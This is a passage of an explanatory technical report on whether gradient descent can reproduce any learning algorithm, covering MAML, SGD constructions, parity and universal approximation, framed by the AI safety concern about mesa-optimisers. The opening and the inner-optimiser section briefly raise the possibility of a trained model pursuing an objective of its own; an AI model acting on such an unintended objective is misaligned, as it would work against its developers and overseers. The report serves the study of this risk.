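# Can gradient descent reproduce any learning algorithm, and what would that mean for optimisers that arise inside trained models?

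## What it means to reproduce a learning algorithm

In machine learning, a universality result is a theorem that some class of neural networks, or some way of training them, can reproduce every member of a broad class of learning algorithms. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved one for networks that take a single training step from a well-chosen starting point. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved another for networks trained over many steps. Such theorems are relevant to a worry in AI safety that training might produce a system which pursues an objective of its own, because on a quick reading they imply that a trained network could contain almost any learning procedure, including ones its designers never intended. How far they support the worry depends on what "reproduce" means, and the word is used in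 several different senses.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The values the units produce for a particular input are called activations. Activations vary from input to input, while the weights stay fixed except during training.

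### Learning algorithms and gradient descent

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a set of training examples and a new input and returns a prediction for that input. If D is the training set, a list of pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and x* is the new input, then the algorithm is a function A whose prediction is A(D, x*). Finn and Levine use this definition. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a learning algorithm as a function that turns D into a classifier, which maps inputs to labels. The two definitions agree for most purposes, since fixing D in A gives a classifier. They differ when one counts running time, because some methods, such as comparing each new input with every stored example, do nearly all their computation when making a prediction.

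Even very simple procedures count as learning algorithms. One is to predict the most common label in D for every x*, though it is a poor one. Another is to fit the best straight line to some points and read a value off it. In the theorems, reproducing a learning algorithm means matching its predictions to within a small error, or at least matching its accuracy, but not necessarily by the same intermediate steps.

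Gradient descent is the method by which engineers train nearly all neural networks. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction lies from the correct label. For each weight, one can compute how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. A step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope. If θ stands for all the weights together, f(x; θ) for the network's output, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then one step on one example is

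θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(f(x; θ), y).

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient for every example in the training set, averages these gradients, and uses the average to take one step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with only one or a few examples at each step.

A model with one weight shows how SGD differs from full-batch gradient descent. Let f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, squared error as the loss, and a learning rate of 0.1. The training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2). On the first example, the slope is −4, so SGD moves w to 0.4. On the second, the slope is now −4.8, so SGD moves w to 0.88. Full-batch gradient descent computes both slopes at the starting value, averages −4 and −8 to get −6, and moves w to 0.6. Averaging loses information, because two examples with slopes of −5 and −7 would have produced the same step, and so would the original two examples in the opposite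 order. This loss matters for universality, since Abbe and Sandon's theorem holds for SGD but fails, under realistic limits on precision, for full-batch training.

### Where a reproduced algorithm can live

Gradient descent on a given network from given starting weights is one learning algorithm, since it turns the dataset D into weights and weights into predictions. The claim that gradient descent can reproduce all the others therefore depends on how freely we can choose the starting weights and the network's architecture.

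A network's starting weights θ can encode a learning algorithm that then takes a single gradient step on a dataset D. The prediction for an input x* is f(x*; θ − α∇L(D, θ)), where L is the average loss over D and α is the learning rate. The update rule is standard, so anything special about the learning algorithm has to come from θ. Finn and Levine study this arrangement because of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which chooses θ by meta-training. Meta-training runs gradient descent over many tasks, adjusting the starting weights so that one or a few further steps on a small new dataset give good predictions.

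An algorithm can also run over a long series of weight updates. In Abbe and Sandon's construction, the designer prepares a network and its starting weights, and SGD then trains the network on one example per step. The resulting weight changes carry out the target algorithm. The designer may tailor the starting weights to that algorithm but not to the particular function it must learn.

The remaining place is the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. When it receives the training examples D and then the new input x*, it outputs g(D, x*; φ), where the weights φ are the same for every dataset. Its activations hold whatever it has learned from D, so resetting them erases it. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can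 improve at a task from examples in their input in much the same way, which researchers call in-context learning.

These boundaries are blurry. Finn and Levine describe an intermediate design in which one network takes in D and outputs new weights for a second network, which then makes the prediction. They point out that the first network could simply copy the data into those weights and leave all the learning to the second. So the location of the learning is partly a matter of labelling as far as expressive power goes. It matters more in practice, because freezing a network's weights stops any learning that works through weight updates but doesn't stop learning in the activations.

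### Three questions for every case

A claim that a network can reproduce an algorithm may mean that the algorithm is expressible, so that some setting of the weights carries it out. Or it may mean that the algorithm is reachable, so that training arrives at such a setting from a realistic starting point and with realistic resources. For every case in this report, the questions are whether the network can express the algorithm, whether training finds it, and what resources each requires in examples, training steps, units or numerical precision.

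Theorists make similar distinctions under other names. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates what a network can represent, what optimisation finds, and how well the result holds up on new data. Abbe and Sandon speak of approximation error, optimisation error and estimation error. Approximation corresponds to expressibility and optimisation to reachability. Estimation falls under cost because it concerns how many examples a network needs before success on the sample carries over to new inputs. Abbe and Sandon considered approximation and estimation already manageable for networks of polynomial size. (A polynomial quantity grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is the usual theoretical standard for "efficient".) The the remaining difficulty was optimisation, because finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard, which means that no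 efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

What training can reach also depends on which starting weights are allowed. Any yes-or-no function that a computer can evaluate in time T has a network of size roughly T² that expresses it, so a designer who knows the target function could write it into the starting weights and no training would be needed. Abbe and Sandon rule this out by distinguishing two problems. In the first, the network must learn a given function from random weights. In the second, the designer may choose the starting weights but doesn't know which function from some class the network will have to learn. Their theorem concerns the second problem. It still allows a designer who knows the target *algorithm* to write that into the starting weights. Goel and colleagues object to Abbe and Sandon's network on these grounds, since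 in their view it does not discover a learning algorithm at all. The objection is fair if the question is what training will produce unaided, but it has no bearing on whether SGD can execute an algorithm that someone has supplied.

### Universal approximation and Turing-completeness

The best-known universality theorems are older than all of this, and they are about expression only. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. Such a network computes

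G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where N is the number of hidden units, the α, w and b are weights, and σ is a continuous curve that approaches 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube, and every margin ε greater than 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to practically any function that could arise in an application, with a looser notion of closeness: the network may miss badly, but only on a set of inputs with small probability.

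With a single input, a very steep σ is almost a step. Subtracting one step from another gives a block of height 1 over a short interval, and a row of blocks with suitable heights approximates any continuous curve, more closely as the blocks get narrower. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a grid with ten cells along each side has 10 cells for one input and 10²⁰ for twenty. Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction and doesn't use blocks, so it doesn't provide the weights. He wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

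What has this to do with learning algorithms? If D always contains the same number of examples, one can string the examples and the new input together into a single long vector. A learning algorithm is then an ordinary function of that vector, and the theorem covers it, at least if the function is reasonably well behaved. Finn and Levine define a "universal learning procedure approximator" in just this way, as a universal approximator whose input is D together with x*. Universality for learning in the activations is therefore nearly free, and tells us correspondingly little. (It does not carry over to a starting point followed by a gradient step, because the classical theorem does not deal with gradients; that case needs a proof of its own.)

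Hornik and colleagues concluded that failures in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of any deterministic relation between input and target. The first concerns whether training can reach a suitable network, and the second concerns how large that network must be. The universal approximation theorem settles neither question. Goel and colleagues point out that a lookup table with one entry for each possible string of d bits is also universal, yet filling in some of its entries doesn't help with the rest.

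Learning algorithms normally accept datasets of any size, so a fixed-length vector is an awkward restriction. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) removed it for recurrent networks by proving that a finite recurrent network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, a property called Turing-completeness. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. The simulation is slower than the original machine only by a constant factor, plus some time to load the input. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal machine, which can run any program.

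Their construction stores an unlimited tape in a limited number of units by splitting the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks and encoding each stack as one activation between 0 and 1. The encoding uses base 4, where the digit 1 stands for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1, so a stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To find the top bit of a stack with value q, a unit computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here that gives 1.25, which is clipped to 1. To remove this top bit, the network computes 4q − 3, which gives 1/4, the code for a stack that holds a single 0. Each operation is a weighted sum followed by clipping, which is all a unit in such a network does.

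Since every learning algorithm that a computer can run is a program, some recurrent network with fixed weights can carry it out. But Siegelmann and Sontag built the weights from a description of the machine, without any training. Their network also stores its memory in the digits of exact fractions, using two binary digits for each stored bit, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number would run out after about 26 bits. Goel and colleagues likewise criticise this line of work for requiring extreme precision, and add that Turing-completeness alone takes no account of efficiency.

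### Two standards for learning

We need a standard of success to judge both reachability and the resources required. The usual one is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. Suppose an unknown function in a known class labels inputs drawn at random from some probability distribution. An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every function in it, every distribution and every choice of two small positive numbers ε and δ, it returns with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε for small mistakes that no finite sample could rule out. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time grow polynomially in the size of the input, 1/ε and 1/δ. PAC learning is demanding because the algorithm must succeed even for the worst function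 and the worst distribution. For their negative results, Abbe and Sandon use a much weaker standard, under which an algorithm only has to beat random guessing by a fixed margin, on average over functions drawn from the class. If every function in the class is equally likely, an algorithm that fails this weaker standard also fails at PAC learning.

In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, an algorithm learns about its data only through averages. It submits a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average value over the whole distribution, correct only to within some tolerance. For example, it might query how often the first bit of the input agrees with the label and receive 0.5, give or take 0.01. Full-batch gradient descent comes close to this pattern, because every component of its gradient is an average over the data, and noise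 or rounding limits the precision of that average. SGD with one example per step does not fit, because each update depends on one particular example. Abbe and Sandon prove that networks trained by SGD can efficiently learn some classes of functions that statistical query algorithms cannot.

### Parity and Gaussian elimination

The standard example of such a class is parity. Each parity function is defined by a subset of the positions in a bit string. It labels a string 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets labelled strings but isn't told the subset, and has to work it out, or at least predict the labels of new strings.

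Take strings of three bits with the hidden subset {1, 3}. The string 110 has a 1 in position 1 and a 0 in position 3, so its label is 1. The string 011 also has label 1. The string 111 has a 1 in both positions, an even number, so its label is 0. Now suppose that the subset is unknown, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ each be 1 if the corresponding position belongs to it and 0 if not. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the three examples become three equations:

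- 110 has label 1: s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 has label 1: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 has label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the equation for 110 to the equation for 111 cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The equation for 011 then gives s₂ = 0, and the equation for 110 gives s₁ = 1. The subset is {1, 3}, so the prediction for the new string 101 is 0. This method is Gaussian elimination, which is taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, and it fully meets the definition of a learning algorithm.

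The choice of examples was a little lucky. If the third example had been 101 instead of 111, its equation would have been the sum of the other two, and the subset {2} would have fitted the data as well as {1, 3}. Some random examples are redundant in this way, so elimination usually needs slightly more examples than there are bits. Even so, with 100 bits, a little over 100 random examples are normally enough to identify the right subset from more than 10³⁰ possibilities.

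Parity is a useful example because the three questions have different answers for it. Goel and colleagues note that a two-layer network can compute any parity function, and Gaussian elimination is a short, fast program. But parities are hard to learn by gradient-based training of ordinary networks, even when the inputs are uniformly random.

### Inner learners and inner optimisers

Outer training is the gradient descent that sets a network's weights before anyone uses it. An inner learner is a learning algorithm that the trained network runs in its activations while its weights stay fixed. For example, a recurrent network that took in labelled strings and performed elimination on them would contain an inner learner.

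Here, an inner optimiser is a trained model, or part of one, that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, count a system as an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for outputs, plans, strategies or similar elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for weight settings with a low loss, and they call it the base optimiser. They call a model it produces a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", if that model is also an optimiser.

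The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone does not settle whether a system meets it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but optimises nothing. The person who designed it did the search. They consider image classifiers generally similar, since training has optimised them for accuracy but they do not run a search themselves.

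Parity shows that an inner learner need not be an inner optimiser. A network that performs elimination learns without searching. It makes a fixed series of additions that ends at the hidden subset, and never compares candidates or computes a score. Another network could solve the same three-bit problem by going through all eight subsets, counting how many labels each one gets right, and keeping the best. This network would be both an inner learner and an inner optimiser. On the three examples above, both networks would return the same subset and make the same predictions from then on, so a theorem that guarantees only matching predictions does not determine which one we have.

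A network can also search without learning. A trained network whose weights encode a road map could take a start and a destination, generate candidate routes, add up their lengths and return the shortest. Hubinger and colleagues give this kind of planning as an example of optimisation. But the network takes in no training examples, and its routes don't improve with use.

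## One gradient step from a learned starting point: the theorem of Finn and Levine

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed MAML, the method of choosing starting weights by meta-training, for problems where a network must learn a new task from a handful of examples. The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop the network starts from weights θ, gets a few examples of task i, and takes one gradient step on them (or a few steps). This gives weights for that task:

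θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

The outer loop measures how well θᵢ′ does on fresh examples of the same task, and adjusts θ to make that loss smaller across tasks. The objective is therefore to choose θ so as to minimise

Σᵢ Lᵢ′(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on the examples the network learns from and Lᵢ′ the loss on the fresh ones. Nothing here requires θ itself to do well on any task. It only matters where a step from θ leads.

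In their simplest experiment, each task was one sine curve with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. After meta-training, the network could adapt to a new curve from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it got the other half roughly right, so the starting weights must have held some information about the general shape of sine curves. A network with ordinary pretraining on the same curves could not do this, because different curves give different outputs for the same input and so there was no single function to learn from them.

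### How a starting point changes what a step does

Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Each task is a line through the origin, y = tx, whose slope t varies across tasks and averages 0. The one-weight model ŷ = cx and the two-weight model ŷ = abx can express exactly the same lines. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the loss is half the squared error, and the squares of the inputs average 1.

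For the single-weight model, the best starting point is c = 0, in the middle of the possible slopes. A step then moves c to 0.01t, one hundredth of the way to the answer. For the two-weight model, MAML has a solution at a = 10 and b = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is a(ab − t) = −10t, so the step moves b to 0.1t. The weight a does not change, because its gradient has b as a factor and b starts at 0. The product ab is now 10 × 0.1t = t, so the model reaches the right answer in one step for any t.

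The two-weight model has an advantage because a controls how strongly the gradient step acts on b. Both models started with the same guess, since ab and c were both 0. So two starting points can represent the same function and still be different learning algorithms. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of deep networks generally control the updates of the layers below, as a does for b here.

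In this example the starting weights control only the size of a step. Finn and Levine asked how much more the starting weights of a large network could control. A recurrent network that reads the dataset can process the examples in whatever way its weights determine, while MAML always applies the same update rule. Finn and Levine proved that, despite this restriction, MAML loses no expressive power if the network is deep enough. Take a single training example (x, y), a new input x*, and any continuous function A(x, y, x*) on a bounded region. For every margin of error there is a network f, with starting weights θ, whose prediction after one step, f(x*; θ′), is within that margin of A(x, y, x*). The network uses only ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

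### The proof for one example

The obstacle is that one step on one example can write very little into one layer. Arrange the layer's weights in a matrix W. Let b be the list of activations entering the layer, and let e be its error signal, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The step changes the weight from unit j to unit i by −αeᵢbⱼ. A layer with 100 units on each side has 10,000 weights, but just 200 numbers determine all the changes. Mathematicians say that such a change has rank 1. If the new input x* later sends activations b* into the layer, the change adds

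−α e (b · b*)

to the layer's output. Whatever x* is, the addition points along the same direction e, and only its size varies, according to how similar b* is to b.

Finn and Levine avoid this limit by stacking N layers that act linearly, so that together they multiply their input by W₁W₂…W_N. (ReLU units are linear as long as their summed inputs never go below 0, which the construction ensures.) Before any update, a single matrix could do the same computation as the stack. But a gradient step changes all N matrices, and each has a different error signal and different activations because different layers lie above and below it. If α is small enough to ignore terms in α², the change in the product is a sum of N rank-1 terms, so it can have rank N.

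The network must also keep apart the information from x, y and x*. It does so with three channels, which the starting weights do not connect to one another:

- The first carries features of the input, φ(x), up through the stack, and no error signal comes back down it.
- The second carries only zeros upward, but the error signal that comes down it contains the label.
- The third carries a single adjustable number, the bias variable, which starts at 0.

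Each weight changes in proportion to an error signal times an activation. The important new connections therefore run from the first channel, which has activations, to the second, which has an error signal. When x* arrives after the step, some of its signal crosses into the second channel, in a pattern that depends on both x and y. At the top of the network is a switch. While the second channel is at 0, the network predicts 0, though in a way that still lets the label into the gradient. Once the second channel is active, a subnetwork h takes its contents and computes the prediction. The whole network after the step is

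f(x*; θ′) = h( −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*) ), with i running from 1 to N.

Here e(y) is the error signal in the second channel, which can be any linear function of the label, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are matrices. The function kᵢ is a kernel, which means it measures the similarity of two inputs. Its value kᵢ(x, x*) is the dot product of Bᵢφ(x) and Bᵢφ(x*). The starting weights of the stack fix all the Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and the designer has wide freedom in choosing them.

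A kernel has the same value if you swap its two inputs. Without the bias variable, the network therefore could not distinguish a training input of 2 and a new input of 5 from the reverse. The bias variable is 0 while the network processes the training input x, but the gradient step makes it nonzero before the network processes the new input x*. The part of the network that computes φ takes this variable as an extra input, so it can encode x and x* differently.

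The last step is to choose the matrices so that the sum preserves x, y and x*. Finn and Levine use a kind of lookup table. They divide the range of x into J cells and the range of x* into L cells, and give each pair of cells its own term in the sum. The kernel for the pair (j, l) is 1 if x lies in cell j and x* in cell l, and 0 otherwise. The error signal e(y) holds J × L copies of the label, one per pair, and the matrix for (j, l) keeps only the matching copy. Suppose there are three cells for each input, x is in cell 2 with label 0.7, and x* is in cell 3. The sum is then a list of nine numbers, with 0.7 in the place for (2, 3) and 0 everywhere else. This list, scaled by −α, determines the label and the two cells. Since h is a universal approximator, it can use them to approximate any continuous function of x, y and x* as closely as the cells allow.

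### More examples, and the conditions

With K examples the gradient is an average over them, and the formula becomes

f(x*; θ′) = h( −(α/K) Σᵢ Σₖ Aᵢ e(yₖ) kᵢ(xₖ, x*) ).

Each example now puts its label in the place for its own cell. If the labels are classes, the list counts how many examples of each class fell into each cell. If they are numbers, Finn and Levine assume that no two examples have the same input, since labels of 2 and 3 in one place would look like a single label of 5. K can be arbitrarily large. In the one-weight model of the previous section, averaging made different datasets indistinguishable because every example acted on the same weight. Here the examples are recorded in different places, so averaging loses only their order.

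The theorem for K examples therefore covers only algorithms that ignore the order of the data. This excludes SGD with one example per step, despite the subtitle's claim that gradient descent can approximate "any learning algorithm". In the one-weight model, SGD ends at 0.88 after the examples (1, 2) and then (2, 2), but at 1.04 in the opposite order.

The target must also be continuous, and the approximation holds only on compact (closed and bounded) sets. The continuity requirement excludes the rule that gives x* the label of the closest training example, because its prediction has a jump halfway between two examples with different labels. A continuous function can still approximate this rule everywhere except close to the jump.

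The last condition is that the gradient of the loss must determine the label, because the label affects the weights only through that gradient. Half the squared error meets this condition, since its slope at a prediction of 0 is −y. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also meets it. With four classes, its slopes are −3/4 for the correct class and 1/4 for each of the others. Absolute error fails because its slope is −1 whenever the label is above the prediction, so at a prediction of 0, labels of 2 and 7 produce the same step. The hinge loss, another classification loss, has the same problem.

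The two losses that qualify each have a problem, though neither threatens the main idea. Under squared error, an example with label 0 has no gradient because the network already predicts 0, so the step records nothing about x. Shifting all the labels to positive values avoids this. Under cross-entropy, the gradients of one example from each class add up to 0. Finn and Levine's claim that the map from labels to gradients is invertible therefore isn't quite true, although a single label can still be recovered. Adding an output for a class that never occurs would fix the problem for several examples.

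### What the construction costs

If the input and label are single numbers, and x and x* each fall into one of 100 cells, the sum needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms. Each term takes a layer, and the appendix sets aside the first and last layers of the stack, so the network has 10,002 linear layers plus the parts below and above them. The second channel must hold 10,000 copies of the label, which makes each layer more than 10,000 units wide. As ordinary fully connected layers, the stack would have about a trillion weights, nearly all of them 0.

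Parity shows how quickly the number of terms in the construction grows. The subset that Gaussian elimination finds does not depend on the order of the examples, so the theorem applies. With three bits there are eight possible strings, and 8 × 8 = 64 terms suffice. With 100 bits the construction needs 2²⁰⁰ terms, or more than 10⁶⁰, while Gaussian elimination takes around a million elementary operations. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network, so it does not conflict with Abbe and Sandon's negative results on full-batch training, which assume limited resources.

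The construction also needs high numerical precision. To keep its matrices invertible, the appendix uses a small number ε where the lookup table would have a 0. Neighbouring layers then need some weights close to √ε and others close to 1/√ε, for example 0.01 and 100 when ε is 0.0001. The learning rate α also has to be small enough to make the terms in α² negligible, which shrinks the signal that h receives.

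Finn and Levine describe this part of the proof as "simple, though inefficient". They think that the kernel formula could lead to a much more efficient version, and that far simpler networks would be enough if the gradient were known to point towards better predictions. Their construction works whether or not the loss goes down, because the gradient step only writes the data into the weights. h alone turns the data into a prediction, and the step leaves h's own weights practically unchanged, so the target algorithm was in the network before the data arrived.

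### What meta-training finds

The proof shows that the starting weights exist, at least for algorithms that meet the conditions, but not that meta-training would find them. Arnold and colleagues point out that it assumes a model that can be meta-trained, and they found models that can't. When they applied MAML to linear classifiers of images, it did little better than guessing, although such classifiers do much better with enough data from each task. Adding linear layers greatly improved the results, even though the models couldn't express any more functions than before. In the two-weight model, meta-training did find the useful starting points, and the runs they plot converge to each of the four.

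Finn and Levine ran experiments on networks of ordinary size, first testing whether a MAML starting point tolerates more gradient steps than it was trained for. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, meta-trained to fit sine curves in five steps, kept improving when it took more, especially on curves outside the training range. They repeated the test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, where the network had to tell 20 unfamiliar characters apart after seeing one drawing of each. A network meta-trained with five steps could take 100 without losing accuracy on new drawings. The same network from a random start learned the 20 drawings perfectly but did badly on any others.

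Finn and Levine then compared MAML with SNAIL and MetaNet, two meta-learners that they class as recurrent. All three performed about equally well on tasks like those in meta-training. MAML did better than the other two on sine curves with amplitudes between 5 and 10, when meta-training had only gone up to 5, and on Omniglot characters that had been sheared or rescaled. On their analysis, gradient-based and recurrent learners have the same expressive power, so that cannot explain the gap. They attribute it to a bias in gradient descent towards reasonable strategies. A gradient step usually pulls the predictions towards the labels even on an unfamiliar task, while a network that learned its own update rule may not behave sensibly there.

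The last experiment tested whether depth helps. The network had to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points in one gradient step. Finn and Levine varied the number of hidden layers from one to five and aimed to keep the total at about 40,000 weights. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as inputs. These gained nothing from a second hidden layer, while MAML improved with depth, as the theory would suggest. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate depth. A one-layer network with 40,000 weights needed more than 20,000 hidden units and performed poorly, so the researchers reported results for one with 250 units, which has far fewer weights. The evidence from adding linear layers is more convincing, since those layers don't change which functions the network can express.

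### Feature reuse

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network trained with MAML learns much in its gradient steps. The steps might reorganise the whole network for each task, or the starting weights might already compute features that suit every task, so that only the last layer needs to change. The last layer has to adapt in either case, because output 1 may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

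They tested this on MiniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, with five classes per task, so guessing would score 20%. First they trained a network with MAML as usual, then froze every layer but the last when adapting it to new tasks. Next they tried ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), a variant in which the inner loop changes only the last layer during meta-training too. Finally they removed the last layer of a network trained with ANIL and used no gradient steps on new tasks. This version, NIL ("no inner loop"), compares a new image's features with those of the labelled images and chooses a label by a vote in which closer matches count for more.

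| Method | What changes on a new task | Accuracy, 1 example per class | Accuracy, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML, lower layers frozen afterwards | Last layer | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| ANIL | Last layer | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | No weights | 48.0% | 62.2% |

The accuracies hardly differ. The same voting method scored only 32.9% and 43.2% with the features of an untrained network, so the learned features are essential. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation. On a scale where 1 means identical, the lower layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through meta-training.

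The rank-1 formula makes it less surprising that voting can replace the gradient step. When only a linear last layer changes, each training example adds its error to the new prediction, weighted by the dot product of its features with those of the new input, so the step is already a vote weighted by similarity. On these benchmarks, then, outer training arrived at a simple learning algorithm that compares new images with labelled ones using good features. It made little use of the changes across many layers that the theorem depends on.

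These results come mainly from benchmarks whose test tasks resemble the training tasks, where fixed features should work best. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites later work on BOIL, a variant of MAML that holds the last layer fixed in the inner loop and changes the layers below it. BOIL did better than MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset. MAML therefore seems to learn to reuse features on easy benchmarks, but training can also produce networks that change more in the inner loop.

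*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies the same objective to language models. It meta-trains a transformer's starting weights so that gradient steps on a long text, taken while the model reads it, improve its predictions for the rest. As in MAML, the outer loop differentiates through the inner steps. The method treats each text as a dataset to learn from, whereas MAML needs a large collection of separate datasets.

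### Matching outputs and carrying out steps

The theorem guarantees nearly the same predictions as the target algorithm, but not the same steps. If the target takes a thousand gradient steps on the training set, the constructed network takes one, and h computes the predictions that the thousand steps would have led to, without passing through the intermediate weights.

The same goes for parity. The update gives h the same list whether the target is elimination or a search through the subsets. Inside h there could be an elimination procedure, a search, or a stored answer for every possible dataset. The proof relies here on universal approximation, which is easiest to picture as the stored answers. So a theorem that one gradient step can reproduce a search algorithm is no reason to expect a search inside the network.

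Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, found a similar gap between behaviour and mechanism in networks that meta-training had actually produced. Each task was a small generator of sequences. The simplest kind used a pair of tokens, such as 5 and 42, and the network had to learn to produce "5 42", "5 42 5 42" and so on. They scored how well its output matched the right distribution, from 0 to 1. Transformers with random starting weights averaged 0.06 after five gradient steps, while those with MAML starting weights averaged 1.00 after one step on 100 sequences.

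The adapted weights can be combined by addition and subtraction. Adding the weights adapted to the pair (1, 5) to those for (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) gives a network that produces the sequences for (1, 6), though it never trained on them. Across 100 such combinations, the average score was again 1.00. The theorem doesn't require this regularity, which suggests that the first and second tokens make separate, additive changes to the weights. Tenenbaum and McCoy haven't yet shown that this additive structure causes the fast learning.

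In a harder set of tasks, each sequence had two stretches of varying length. One can describe such a task equivalently by the lengths of the first stretch and the whole sequence, or by the lengths of the two stretches. The researchers meta-trained ten recurrent networks with the same architecture, tasks and objective, and used the weight arithmetic to test which description each network followed. Three followed the first, five followed the second, and two fitted none of the descriptions the researchers tried.

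## Networks built so that SGD runs any efficient algorithm

Finn and Levine's construction has to process a whole dataset in one averaged gradient step. SGD takes many steps, each on one example, so it can run an algorithm that reads an example, updates its memory, and moves on to the next. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD on a suitably prepared network can run any efficient learning algorithm this way.

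The theorem concerns inputs of n bits with yes-or-no labels. The labels are given by an unknown function F, drawn from a probability distribution over functions, and the inputs are drawn from a distribution of their own. Suppose that some algorithm, running in polynomial time on polynomially many examples, predicts the label of a new input correctly with probability α. Then some network of polynomial size, with particular starting weights and a particular learning rate, predicts correctly with probability α − o(1) after polynomially many steps of SGD, where the o(1) term shrinks to 0 as n grows. A designer can compute the starting weights in polynomial time without knowing F. The theorem also covers weak algorithms, so if the original gets 60% of labels right, the network gets very nearly 60% right.

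### How a gradient step writes to memory

An algorithm that takes its examples one at a time repeatedly computes its new memory from its current memory and the next example. If the algorithm is efficient, a circuit of polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates can compute this update. Another such circuit can compute a prediction from the final memory and a new input. The network therefore needs to implement both circuits and store the memory, and training must update the stored memory to match the first circuit's output without changing the part that implements the circuits.

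Both parts depend on an unusual nonlinear function for the units. It outputs 2 for sums above 3/2, −2 for sums below −3/2, and the cube of the sum between −1 and 1. A unit that acts as a gate outputs 2 for true and −2 for false. An AND gate adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The function then outputs 2 in the first case and −2 in the others. The gradient for any weight is a product that includes the slope of the function at the unit the weight feeds. Every gate operates where the function is flat, so that slope is always 0 and SGD does not change the circuit's weights.

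Each bit of memory is stored as the sign of one weight, positive for 0 and negative for 1. The circuit reads the bit through a unit attached to that weight. It writes the bit through two paths from this unit to the network's output, one for steps when the network outputs 1 and one for steps when it outputs −1. The circuit opens or closes each path with a control unit. On a closed path, the control signal exactly cancels the signal from memory, so the next unit receives 0. That unit cubes its input, and the cube function has zero slope at 0, so no gradient gets through and the bit stays as it is.

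On an open path, the weights have a nonzero gradient whenever the network's output is wrong. The designer chooses the learning rate so that the step subtracts exactly twice the weight. A weight w then becomes w − 2w = −w, which flips the bit. An even number of weights along the path flip together, so the signs cancel and the path's contribution to the output stays the same. If the output is right, the loss is at its minimum, so every gradient is 0 and no weight changes.

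The circuit never receives the label, which SGD uses only to compute the loss, so the circuit cannot directly compute what the memory should contain after each example. Abbe and Sandon get round this by attaching a random bit to each input. Suppose the input is 110 and the random bit is 1. The circuit uses 1 as a provisional label, computes the memory contents that the example (110, 1) would lead to, and opens the paths for the bits that would have to change. It also makes the network output 0, the opposite label. If the true label is 1, the output is wrong and the gradient flips the chosen bits. If the true label is 0, the output is right, so the memory stays the same and the example is wasted.

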